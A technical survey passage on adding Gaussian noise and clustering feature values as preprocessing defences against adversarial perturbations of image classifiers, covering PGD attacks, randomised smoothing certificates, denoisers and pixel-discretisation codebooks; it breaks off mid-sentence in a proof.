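# Adding noise to inputs and clustering feature values as a defence against adversarial perturbations

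## Adversarial perturbations and the two preprocessing steps

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to the input of a machine-learning classifier to cause an error. In images, the change is often too faint for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that for every deep network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a barely visible change that led to a wrong label. Other researchers have since produced such changes for speech recognisers and malware detectors.

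Many defences retrain the classifier, but others leave it unchanged and alter every input before classifying it. The defender adds random noise to the input, replaces each value with the nearest of a few cluster centres, or does one and then the other. Both steps take little computation and work with any existing classifier, even one that the defender did not train. Zhang and Liang (2019) propose such a defence in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, but they concede that earlier input transformations rarely withstand an attacker with full knowledge of them.

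### Budgets and accuracies

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts an altered input $x'$ as adversarial if the classifier mislabels it and the change is small, meaning that the distance between $x'$ and the original $x$ is at most some number $\epsilon$, the attacker's budget. The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms are common measures of this distance. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attacker may change every value in the input by up to $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes may be at most $\epsilon$, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

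A common $\ell_\infty$ budget for small colour images is 8/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, or eight steps up or down on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Budgets in the two norms cannot be compared directly. An attacker who changes each of 3,072 values by the full 8/255 moves the image by about 1.74 in $\ell_2$ distance. Some papers measure robustness without a fixed budget. *DeepFool* (2015), for example, defines the adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label and uses its size as the measure.

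Carlini and colleagues admit that neither norm describes real attackers well, since they may have no reason to keep the change small. They argue that norms are still useful because a model which fails under these narrow rules will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

Papers on defences report up to three accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a particular attack. This is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack within the budget, because a better attack than the one tested may exist. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no change within the budget can cause an error. For many defences, the gap between the two bounds is wide.

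### How an attacker finds the change

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

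$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ the step size. At each step the attacker computes the gradient, which gives for every input value the direction that raises the loss. The attacker adds $\alpha$ to the values with a positive gradient and subtracts it from those with a negative one. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original. Twenty to a hundred steps of size $\epsilon/10$ is a typical setting. A single step of size $\epsilon$ is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

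The loss has many local peaks, so PGD could get stuck on a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final loss values clustered tightly, and from this and similar runs they conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better.

That conjecture concerns networks whose gradients are informative, and both preprocessing steps interfere with gradients. The output of a rounding step stays constant over small changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and fresh noise gives a different gradient at every draw. Plain PGD can therefore fail to find adversarial examples for a preprocessed classifier even when many exist, a problem called gradient masking. Attackers can address it by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation (BPDA) and averaging over many draws of the noise (EOT).

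### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and the whole defence, except that a randomised defence may keep secret the random numbers it draws at test time. Carlini and colleagues allow this secret because the defender can replace it at will and no query reveals the next draw. They take the rule from cryptography, where the designer assumes that the enemy has the algorithm and lacks only the key. A fixed secret vector added to every output fails their test because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. A fixed secret codebook of cluster centres seems closer to the fixed vector than to fresh random numbers, at least where an attacker can use queries to find the points at which the output jumps.

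A query-only attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) separates attackers who receive the classifier's scores from those who receive only the final label, which makes the attack harder. An attacker can also build the perturbation on a different model and hope that it fools the target too. Szegedy and colleagues found that this sometimes works, even between networks trained on different data.

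For preprocessing, the distinction between uninformed and adaptive attackers matters more than any of these. An uninformed attacker builds the attack without taking the preprocessing into account, but may still know every weight of the base classifier (the model behind the preprocessing) and run PGD on that model alone. An adaptive attacker designs the attack against the complete system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires the adaptive attack to come after the defender has fully specified the defence, and requires a new attack if the defence changes. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying uninformed attackers except to show that a defence fails even against them.

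### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a linear score. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and a score $w \cdot x$ in which every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises each value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each value with a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of the 3,072 contributions now points the same way, and the score moves by

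$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

Now replace the chosen change with independent random noise whose standard deviation is also 8/255. The contributions point in random directions and mostly cancel. The score moves by a random amount with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

The chosen change is about 55 times as effective, and 55 is the square root of 3,072. Larger images widen the gap.

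On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with deliberately chosen changes whose standard deviation was about 0.06. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly labelled. The linear picture predicts a gap of this order, since the square root of 784 is 28.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the square-root relation for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to any classifier whose decision boundary, the surface between labels, is smooth and nearly flat. For the ImageNet photographs in their tests, the factor is about 400. They also showed that if an attacker can use only $m$ randomly chosen directions out of the $d$ in input space, the required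 change grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$. Four networks matched that formula to within about 10% on average, in tests where $m/d$ was as low as 1/100. This is discouraging for a defender, because a filter that blocked 99% of the attacker's directions at random would make the required change only ten times larger.

The weakness does not depend on a fault in training either. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, the usual type for images, with random, untrained weights. They proved that one gradient step finds an adversarial change whose $\ell_2$ size is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, which is essentially the smallest possible. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover the common ReLU.

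### The two steps as maps

Write $f$ for the base classifier. The noise step adds an independent Gaussian draw to every value:

$$N_\sigma(x) = x + n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The clustering step uses a codebook $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_k\}$ of $k$ centres and replaces each feature $x_i$ of the input with the nearest one:

$$Q_C(x)_i = \underset{c \in C}{\mathrm{argmin}}\ \|x_i - c\|_2.$$

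With one step, the defended system returns $f(N_\sigma(x))$ or $f(Q_C(x))$. With both, it returns $f(Q_C(N_\sigma(x)))$, the order Zhang and Liang use in their defence, randomised discretisation (RandDisc). The defender can fix the codebook in advance or compute it from each input.

The definition of a feature depends on the system. In RandDisc it is the colour of one pixel, so $x_i$ is a point in three-dimensional colour space, or a single grey value for a black-and-white image. A feature can also be a small square patch of pixels or, in speech, a frame of audio lasting a few hundredths of a second, which the system describes by a list of numbers such as the energy in each frequency band. For the same number of centres, rounding is coarser when features are larger. Sixteen centres can passably reproduce the colours of a simple photograph, but rounding whole patches to sixteen centres discards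 far more information.

Three other defences are easy to confuse with these steps. One is training on noisy data, which changes the classifier's weights and may leave test inputs untouched. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST with noise as large as the perturbation allowed to the attacker, and the network still mislabelled 86% to 90% of inputs under FGSM, against 89% for a network without such training. Their explanation, which follows from the linear example, is that random noise rarely points in the harmful direction, so the network seldom sees a hard case during training. A defender who also adds noise at test time needs a separate comparison to tell which of the two helped.

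Adversarial training puts attacked inputs into the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues brought the same error rate down to 17.9% this way. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of changes within the budget. The attacker's search sits inside, and training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the attacker has done the worst. It costs clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at the 8/255 budget. Their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, ran from 27% to 64%, and their clean accuracy from 82% to 94%. A preprocessing defence that claims much more than this without any retraining deserves a hard look at the attack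 behind the figure.

Other methods alter the network's hidden layers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adjusts the signals inside the network and reports a 4.99% gain under its combined attacks for a network that had already gone through adversarial training. The method leaves the input unchanged, so this result is not direct evidence about adding noise to inputs or clustering feature values.

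### What the defender hopes for

The hope behind the noise step is that random variation will drown the attacker's careful pattern, or that an average over many noisy copies will cancel it. The linear example gives no support to the second version. If $\delta$ is the attacker's change, the score of the noisy input is

$$w \cdot (x + \delta + n) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \delta + w \cdot n.$$

Averaging removes the last term, the defender's own noise, but leaves the attacker's 0.96 in place. Adding enough noise to mask the perturbation works little better. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, already heavy for an image, moves the score by about 0.14. The noise would need a standard deviation of 1.74 to match 0.96, which is wider than the whole range from black to white.

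If noise helps, it is because real networks are not linear, so its effect depends on the shape of the decision boundary. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as small pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. If that is right, noise moves the attacked input out of its pocket, and most noisy copies get the correct label. The results of Fawzi and colleagues instead suggest that boundaries are close to the image and nearly flat. When an attacker pushes an input across a flat boundary, more than half of its noisy copies also lie on the wrong side, so a majority vote returns the same wrong label. Noise can still support a guarantee, but only for inputs that start far enough from the boundary relative to the perturbation budget.

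Clustering, by contrast, is meant to remove the perturbation entirely through rounding. If every feature is still assigned to its original centre, $Q_C(x + \delta)$ equals $Q_C(x)$ exactly, so the attack doesn't change the classifier's input. Zhang and Liang observe that the pixel colours of an image often form clusters, which leaves many pixels close enough to a centre that a small perturbation won't change their assignment. But a tiny perturbation can move a pixel about halfway between two centres from one to the other. They add noise first because of these pixels. The noise makes the choice of centre random, so the attacker can only change the probability of each choice.

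## What can be proved about added noise

A single noisy copy of an input produces a random label, but a majority vote over many noisy copies is nearly deterministic, and there is a proof of how far an attacker can move the input without changing it. To take the vote, the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs each copy through the base classifier $f$ and returns the most frequent label. With unlimited copies, the result is

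$$g(x) = \underset{c}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+n) = c\big], \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The function $g$ is called the smoothed classifier, and the technique is called randomised smoothing. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence in 2019 under the name PixelDP. They derived their guarantee from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's record can change a published statistic, and it was correct but loose. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) replaced it with the largest guarantee that can be proved from the vote shares alone.

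### The certificate and why it holds

Let $A$ be the label that $f$ returns most often on noisy copies of $x$, with probability $p_A$, and let $p_B$ be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ returns $A$ for every input within $\ell_2$ distance $R$ of $x$, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$. The PixelDP formula gives about 0.20 for the same values.

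The proof is based on the worst base classifier $f$ that the defender could have. The noisy copies of $x$ form a Gaussian cloud around it. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud to $x + \delta$ but can't change its shape. The defender knows only that $f$ gives label $A$ to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. The worst $f$ assigns $A$ to points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the moved one, because the share labelled $A$ then falls the most when the cloud moves.

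For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the densities at a point $z$ is $\exp(\delta \cdot z/\sigma^2 + \text{constant})$. It depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst region for $A$ is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat plane at right angles to $\delta$. The plane must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from $x$ for the region to contain the right share of the original cloud. When the attacker moves the centre by $\|\delta\|$ towards the plane, the share of $A$ drops to

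$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The same argument shows that the runner-up's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Label $A$ wins as long as its share is larger than the runner-up's, and solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives $R$. In the example, an attack of size 0.5 moves the cloud by one standard deviation, so $A$'s share can fall from 90% to 61% and the runner-up's can rise from 10% to 39%. An attack of size 0.64 can bring both shares to 50%.

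Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone, because the half-space classifier changes its label just beyond $R$. The theorem holds for any $f$, even a random one. A defender can therefore put a denoiser or a clustering step between the noise and the classifier and keep the certificate, as long as that step uses only the noisy copy and not the original input.

### Sampling and the remaining error

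Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to count how often that label appears. From the count they calculate a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$ on $p_A$. They assign all the remaining probability to the runner-up, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. The procedure abstains if the bound is one half or less.

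The confidence bound fails with probability at most 0.001, so for each input the chance of certifying too large a radius is also at most 0.001. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the certified radius is 0.63, just below the ideal 0.64. With 90 votes out of 100, it is only about 0.38.

Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified, because a finite sample cannot show that $p_A$ is 1 even if all the copies agree. The largest radius is about $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000 copies, $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 and $1.5\sigma$ with 100. Certified accuracy therefore falls abruptly to zero at some radius for every choice of $\sigma$.

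*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on deterministic certificates for networks with up to a billion parameters, objects that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and that a lower rate would require many more noisy copies. The first objection is fair, but the second depends on the input. In the example with 90,000 votes, lowering the error probability to one in a million reduces the radius by less than 1%. The ceiling on the radius drops from $3.8\sigma$ to $3.6\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to the error probability. The amount of computation is harder to dismiss, because each certificate needs thousands of passes through the network. Cohen and colleagues' certificates took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time.

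Ordinary classification needs fewer copies than certification. With 100 copies and $\sigma = 0.25$, their ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds per image, got 65% right and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. The certificate protects against wrong labels, but an attacker can still cause abstentions. A change just inside the certified radius can bring the top two labels close to a tie, and the finite vote then often returns no label.

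### One noisy pass

Many noise defences classify one noisy copy instead of taking a vote, so the certificate doesn't cover them. In the example with $p_A = 0.9$, a single noisy copy gets a different label 10% of the time even without an attack. Under an attack of size 0.5, the proof's bound on that share is 39%, although the vote would still return the original label.

If the defence fails on each pass independently with probability 39%, an attacker who can submit the same input five times succeeds at least once about 91% of the time. Zhang and Liang's guarantee for RandDisc concerns a different quantity, the KL divergence between two probability distributions. Experiments are needed to show whether single-pass noise resists attack in practice.

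### What averaging can and cannot change

More noise does not necessarily mean more robustness, even though $\sigma$ is a factor in the certificate. For example, suppose $f$ is a linear classifier that returns the sign of the score $w \cdot x + b$. Noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, so most noisy copies stay on the same side of the boundary as $x$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ and $f$ are the same function in this case, and that the certified radius is the distance from $x$ to the boundary, $|w \cdot x + b|/\|w\|$, which does not depend on $\sigma$.

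Suppose the distance to the boundary is 0.64. With $\sigma = 0.5$, 90% of the noisy copies keep their label, and with $\sigma = 1$, only 74% do. The radius is 0.64 in both cases because the smaller vote share cancels the larger $\sigma$, so the vote measures the distance to the boundary without increasing it.

For a curved score $h$, a second-order expansion shows what averaging does:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(x+n)] \approx h(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x_i^2}(x).$$

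The first-order term disappears because the noise has mean zero. The sum of second derivatives is negative at a peak and positive in a hollow, so averaging lowers peaks and raises hollows. For a linear score the sum is zero, so averaging leaves it unchanged. If the curvature is the same everywhere, averaging shifts the whole score by a constant and does not change the slope that the attacker climbs. Averaging can reduce the attacker's gain only if the curvature varies.

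The effect of averaging over the noise depends on how large $\sigma$ is relative to the distance over which the score varies. If the score has a ripple of wavelength $\lambda$ in one direction, averaging multiplies the ripple's height by exactly $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a ripple of wavelength 0.5 shrinks to less than 1% of its height, but one of wavelength 5 keeps 95%. The noise therefore removes nearly all of what an attacker could gain from the short ripple, but little of the gain from the long one.

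Cohen and colleagues give an example in which noise removes an error completely, although they use it to show that their certificate can be far too small. The input is a single number, and $f$ returns the wrong label in a narrow strip around zero and the right one everywhere else. If $\sigma = 1$ and the strip reaches from −0.61 to 0.61, about 54% of the noisy copies of zero land outside it. The vote is then right at zero and everywhere else, so no attack of any size can succeed. Yet the certificate at zero only rules out attacks up to size 0.1, because a classifier with a flat boundary that close would give the same 54% vote share.

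The strip resembles the small pockets of error that Szegedy and colleagues described, and the linear classifier's boundary resembles the nearly flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues measured. If real boundaries are flat at the scale of $\sigma$, adding noise alone will not move them, so a larger certified radius must come from a different base classifier.

### Preparing the base classifier for noise

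Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 in $\ell_2$ distance, more than forty times the radius of 0.64 in the example. A classifier trained only on clean images cannot be expected to label such noisy copies correctly. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied the vote to a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, without first adapting it to noise. The resulting classifier had a clean accuracy of 12% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 4% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

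The usual remedy is to train the base classifier on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues did this for the same type of network and reached 67% clean and 49% certified accuracy. They got the best results when the training noise matched the noise used in the vote, and too little training noise seemed to hurt more than too much.

The second-order expansion also explains what this training does to the classifier. If $L$ is the loss, the average loss over noisy copies is approximately

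$$L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and its trace is the sum of its eigenvalues. Lowering the noisy loss therefore puts pressure on the curvature as well. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, argue that noise training reduces these eigenvalues, and that lower curvature in turn makes the network's internal features more stable under Gaussian noise. They build on an older result by Bishop, who showed that training with input noise is approximately equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation, a penalty that favours smooth functions.

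Low curvature alone doesn't stop an attacker, since a linear score has no curvature and is still easy to move. The size of the noise matters too. Goodfellow and colleagues gained little from noise training on MNIST, but their noise was no larger per pixel than the attacker's change, $\epsilon$. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image received the same label, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ could certify that label only within an $\ell_2$ distance of about $3.8\epsilon$. An attacker who changes all 784 pixels by $\epsilon$ moves the image by $28\epsilon$.

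Training with noise lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues labelled 83% of clean images correctly at $\sigma = 0.12$, 77% at 0.25, 66% at 0.5 and 47% at 1. But larger values of $\sigma$ make it possible to certify larger radii. At a radius of 1, the classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ certified no images and the one with $\sigma = 0.5$ certified 22%. Training an ImageNet base classifier took about three days on four graphics cards.

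### Denoising before classification

Salman and colleagues avoid retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser, a network that removes Gaussian noise from images, in front of it and applying the vote to the pair. Earlier defences used denoisers to remove the attacker's perturbation, and adaptive attacks broke them. Here the denoiser only has to remove the defender's own noise, whose distribution the defender knows exactly, because the proof covers the attacker's perturbation.

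They trained some denoisers to reproduce the clean image and others to make the classifier return the label it gives to the clean image. When the defender could compute gradients through the classifier, certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 rose from 4% to 33%. It reached 31% when they trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers, as a customer of a commercial image-recognition service would have to do. Both results are well below those of noise training, and the defender must train a separate denoiser for every noise level.

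A much better denoiser closes the gap. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used diffusion models, which generate images by learning to reverse the gradual addition of noise. Such a model expects an image scaled by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ plus noise of variance $1 - \alpha_t$, where $t$ is a step in its noise schedule. The defender picks the step at which

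$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t},$$

multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and runs the denoiser once. Running all the usual steps is slower, and classifiers were less accurate on the resulting images. The researchers suspect that the extra steps destroy information about the original image, because each one adds a little new noise.

This system certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a budget of 0.5 without retraining. The table compares it with the earlier systems. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent, at the noise level each team reported for that budget.

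| System on ImageNet | $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 | $\ell_2$ budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 33 / 16 | not reported |
| Standard classifier, noise only | 12 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Standard classifier with trained denoiser | 60 / 33 | 38 / 14 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 67 / 49 | 57 / 37 |
| Diffusion denoiser and large classifier | 82.8 / 71.1 | 77.1 / 54.3 |

The comparison is not quite fair to the older systems. The classifier behind the diffusion model has 305 million parameters, benefits from extra training data and gets 88.6% of clean images right on its own. The denoiser adds 552 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, where the models are smaller, the denoiser and classifier together process 825 images per second on a data-centre graphics card, so the 100,000 copies for one certificate take about two minutes. The diffusion system also loses its advantage at large radii. At a radius of 3, it certifies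 13.1% of ImageNet images, against 23.4% for the best system with a specially trained classifier.

### The limit for per-value budgets

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can change all $d$ values by $\epsilon$, which moves the input by $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ in $\ell_2$ distance. A certified radius $R$ therefore covers an $\ell_\infty$ budget of only $R/\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 3/255 per value. For a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, it covers about 0.3/255, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

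Other noise distributions cannot avoid this growth with dimension. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered noise that protects every possible base classifier against an $\ell_p$ budget $\epsilon$ with $p > 2$. They proved that for 99% of the values its variance must be at least of order

$$d^{\,1-2/p}\,\epsilon^2\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2},$$

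where $\gamma$ is the gap between the scores of the top two labels. For $\ell_\infty$, the power of $d$ is 1, so the standard deviation must grow like $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. Gaussian noise already has this growth. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for any noise that the defender draws independently and from the same distribution for each value.

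At a budget of 8/255, $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and about 16 for the larger photograph, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. The theorem leaves a constant factor open, so these figures give only the rough scale of the noise. Blum and colleagues conclude that as images get larger, the noise must eventually drown out the useful information.

A construction by Cohen and colleagues somewhat improves the prospects for large images. Averaging each block of two by two pixels before classification halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the defended system can tolerate twice the $\sigma$ and certify twice the $\ell_2$ radius. The full image has four times as many values as the averaged one, so $\sqrt{d}$ also doubles and the $\ell_\infty$ guarantee stays the same. A large photograph can thus keep the guarantee of roughly 3/255 that a small one has, if its subject is still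 recognisable after shrinking. Proving a larger $\ell_\infty$ guarantee would require more knowledge of the particular classifier, since the limit of Blum and colleagues concerns noise that works for all classifiers.

Changing the norm doesn't solve the problem either. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to all values. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists a uniform-noise method by Yang and colleagues that certifies 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a radius of 3 is only about 0.25/255 per value, so the guarantee is useful against an attacker who changes a few pixels but not against one who changes all of them.

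### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tries to reduce the trade-off between clean accuracy and large certified radii by selecting a noise level $\sigma$ for each input. An attacker could exploit this, because a change to the input might also change the selected $\sigma$. The method therefore uses one smoothed classifier to select $\sigma$ and another to select the label, and certifies both decisions. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the combined error probability stays at 0.001.

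On CIFAR-10, the system of Sun and colleagues certifies 45.3% at a radius of 0.5, against 39.2% for the best earlier method with variable noise. Fixed noise still certifies more if the defender knows the budget in advance. In the same comparison, the diffusion system with $\sigma = 0.25$ reaches 57.0% at that radius, but it certifies nothing at 1. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues' system also certifies less than fixed noise at small radii, with 60.6% at 0.5 and 48.0% at 1, compared with 64.4% and 52.4% for a fixed $\sigma = 0.5$. At a radius of 2, however, the fixed system drops to zero and theirs still certifies 17.0%, so their single system covers a wider range of radii. On CIFAR-10, a certificate takes 22.6 seconds with 10,000 copies, compared with 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing.

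*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reduces the computation needed for certification by calculating how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification nearly ten times as fast. The approximation should be most accurate where the network is close to linear at the scale of $\sigma$, so inputs near irregular boundaries would be a good test of the method.

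Even with better certificates, a deployed model might not be secure. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes the guarantee as applying to additive perturbations. An attacker can easily exceed the certified distance by rotating an image slightly or replacing part of it, while leaving the subject recognisable.

Even within the additive setting, guarantees are still weak at the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which requires an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74. At 1.75, the system of Sun and colleagues certifies 8.8% of test images, whereas a classifier that returns the same label for every input would certify 10%, because the ten classes are equally common. Classifiers trained for large radii can do better, but their certified accuracy is still far below the robust accuracy that the best adversarially trained models reach in attack tests at this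 budget.

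## What clustering alone does to a small change

Clustering without noise is deterministic, so its effect on a small change depends only on where the original value lies relative to the borders between centres. The simplest codebook spaces $k$ centres evenly between 0 and 1. Rounding to it has the formula

$$Q_k(x)_i = \frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x_i + 0.5 \rfloor}{k-1},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. This is the colour-depth reduction that Xu, Evans and Qi proposed as part of a defence called feature squeezing. It is a special case of the nearest-centre rule $Q_C$, which puts the border between two neighbouring centres halfway between them.

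With $k = 2$, the centres are 0 and 1 and the border between them is at 0.5. Suppose the attacker adds 0.03 to a pixel, which is about 8/255. A pixel at 0.10 moves to 0.13 and still rounds to 0, so the classifier's input does not change. A pixel at 0.48 moves to 0.51 and now rounds to 1 instead of 0, so the classifier's input changes by 1, about 33 times the amount the attacker added.

These two effects can cancel exactly. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the attacker raises each by $\epsilon$, a share $\epsilon(k-1)$ of them cross a border, and each of those jumps by $1/(k-1)$. The average increase is $\epsilon$, the same as without rounding. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, rounding to eight levels blocks 78% of the attacker's changes and enlarges the other 22%, so the score still moves by about 0.96 on average. The $\ell_2$ size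 of the change grows from 1.74 to about 3.7. For a linear score, clustering therefore helps only if fewer values lie near the borders than would if they were spread evenly.

### Separable and representative codebooks

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether a codebook fitted to the data could achieve this. In their account, a good codebook must be separable, meaning that its centres are far enough apart that a small change rarely moves a pixel to another centre. It must also be representative, meaning that some classifier can still reach good accuracy on the clustered images.

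Fitting the codebook to the data can help keep classes distinct and remove small changes. If images have a single pixel, whose value is near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other, rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes into 1. A codebook with centres at 0.6 and 1 keeps them apart, and a pixel can change by almost 0.2 and still be assigned to the same centre.

In other cases no codebook has both properties. Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is divided into many narrow intervals that alternate between two classes. If there are far fewer centres than intervals, each centre collects images from both classes and accuracy is poor. If there are about as many, the centres are so close together that the attacker can easily move a pixel from one to the next.

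Chen and colleagues built codebooks in two ways. Their density algorithm counts how often each colour occurs in the training images, makes the most frequent one a centre, deletes all colours within a distance $r$ of it and repeats this until it has $k$ centres. K-medoids starts with $k$ randomly chosen pixels as centres and swaps a centre for another pixel whenever this reduces the total distance from pixels to their nearest centres. Only the density algorithm enforces a minimum distance between centres. They also tried k-means, but it is sensitive to outliers and gave worse results.

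### A model in which clustering works

Chen and colleagues proved that clustering defeats every attack within a certain budget for an idealised kind of image. Each image starts as a skeleton in which every pixel has one of $k$ true colours. These colours are equally common overall and at least $\Gamma$ apart. Random noise then shifts each pixel by at most $\Gamma/8$, and the probability of a shift of size $t$ is proportional to $\exp(-t^2/\sigma^2)$.

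The defender does not know the true colours, so they use the density algorithm to estimate them from training images. With high probability, every centre the algorithm finds is within a distance $\nu$ of a true colour. For a very large training set, $\nu$ approaches $\sigma\sqrt{\ln k}$, so it is larger for a codebook with more colours. The theorem requires $\Gamma > 16\nu$ and covers every attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of up to $5\nu$.

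The reasoning takes a few lines. After the attack, a pixel is at most $\Gamma/8 + 5\nu$ from its true colour and hence at most $\Gamma/8 + 6\nu$ from the matching centre. Its distance to any other centre is at least $7\Gamma/8 - 6\nu$. The matching centre is certain to be nearer if

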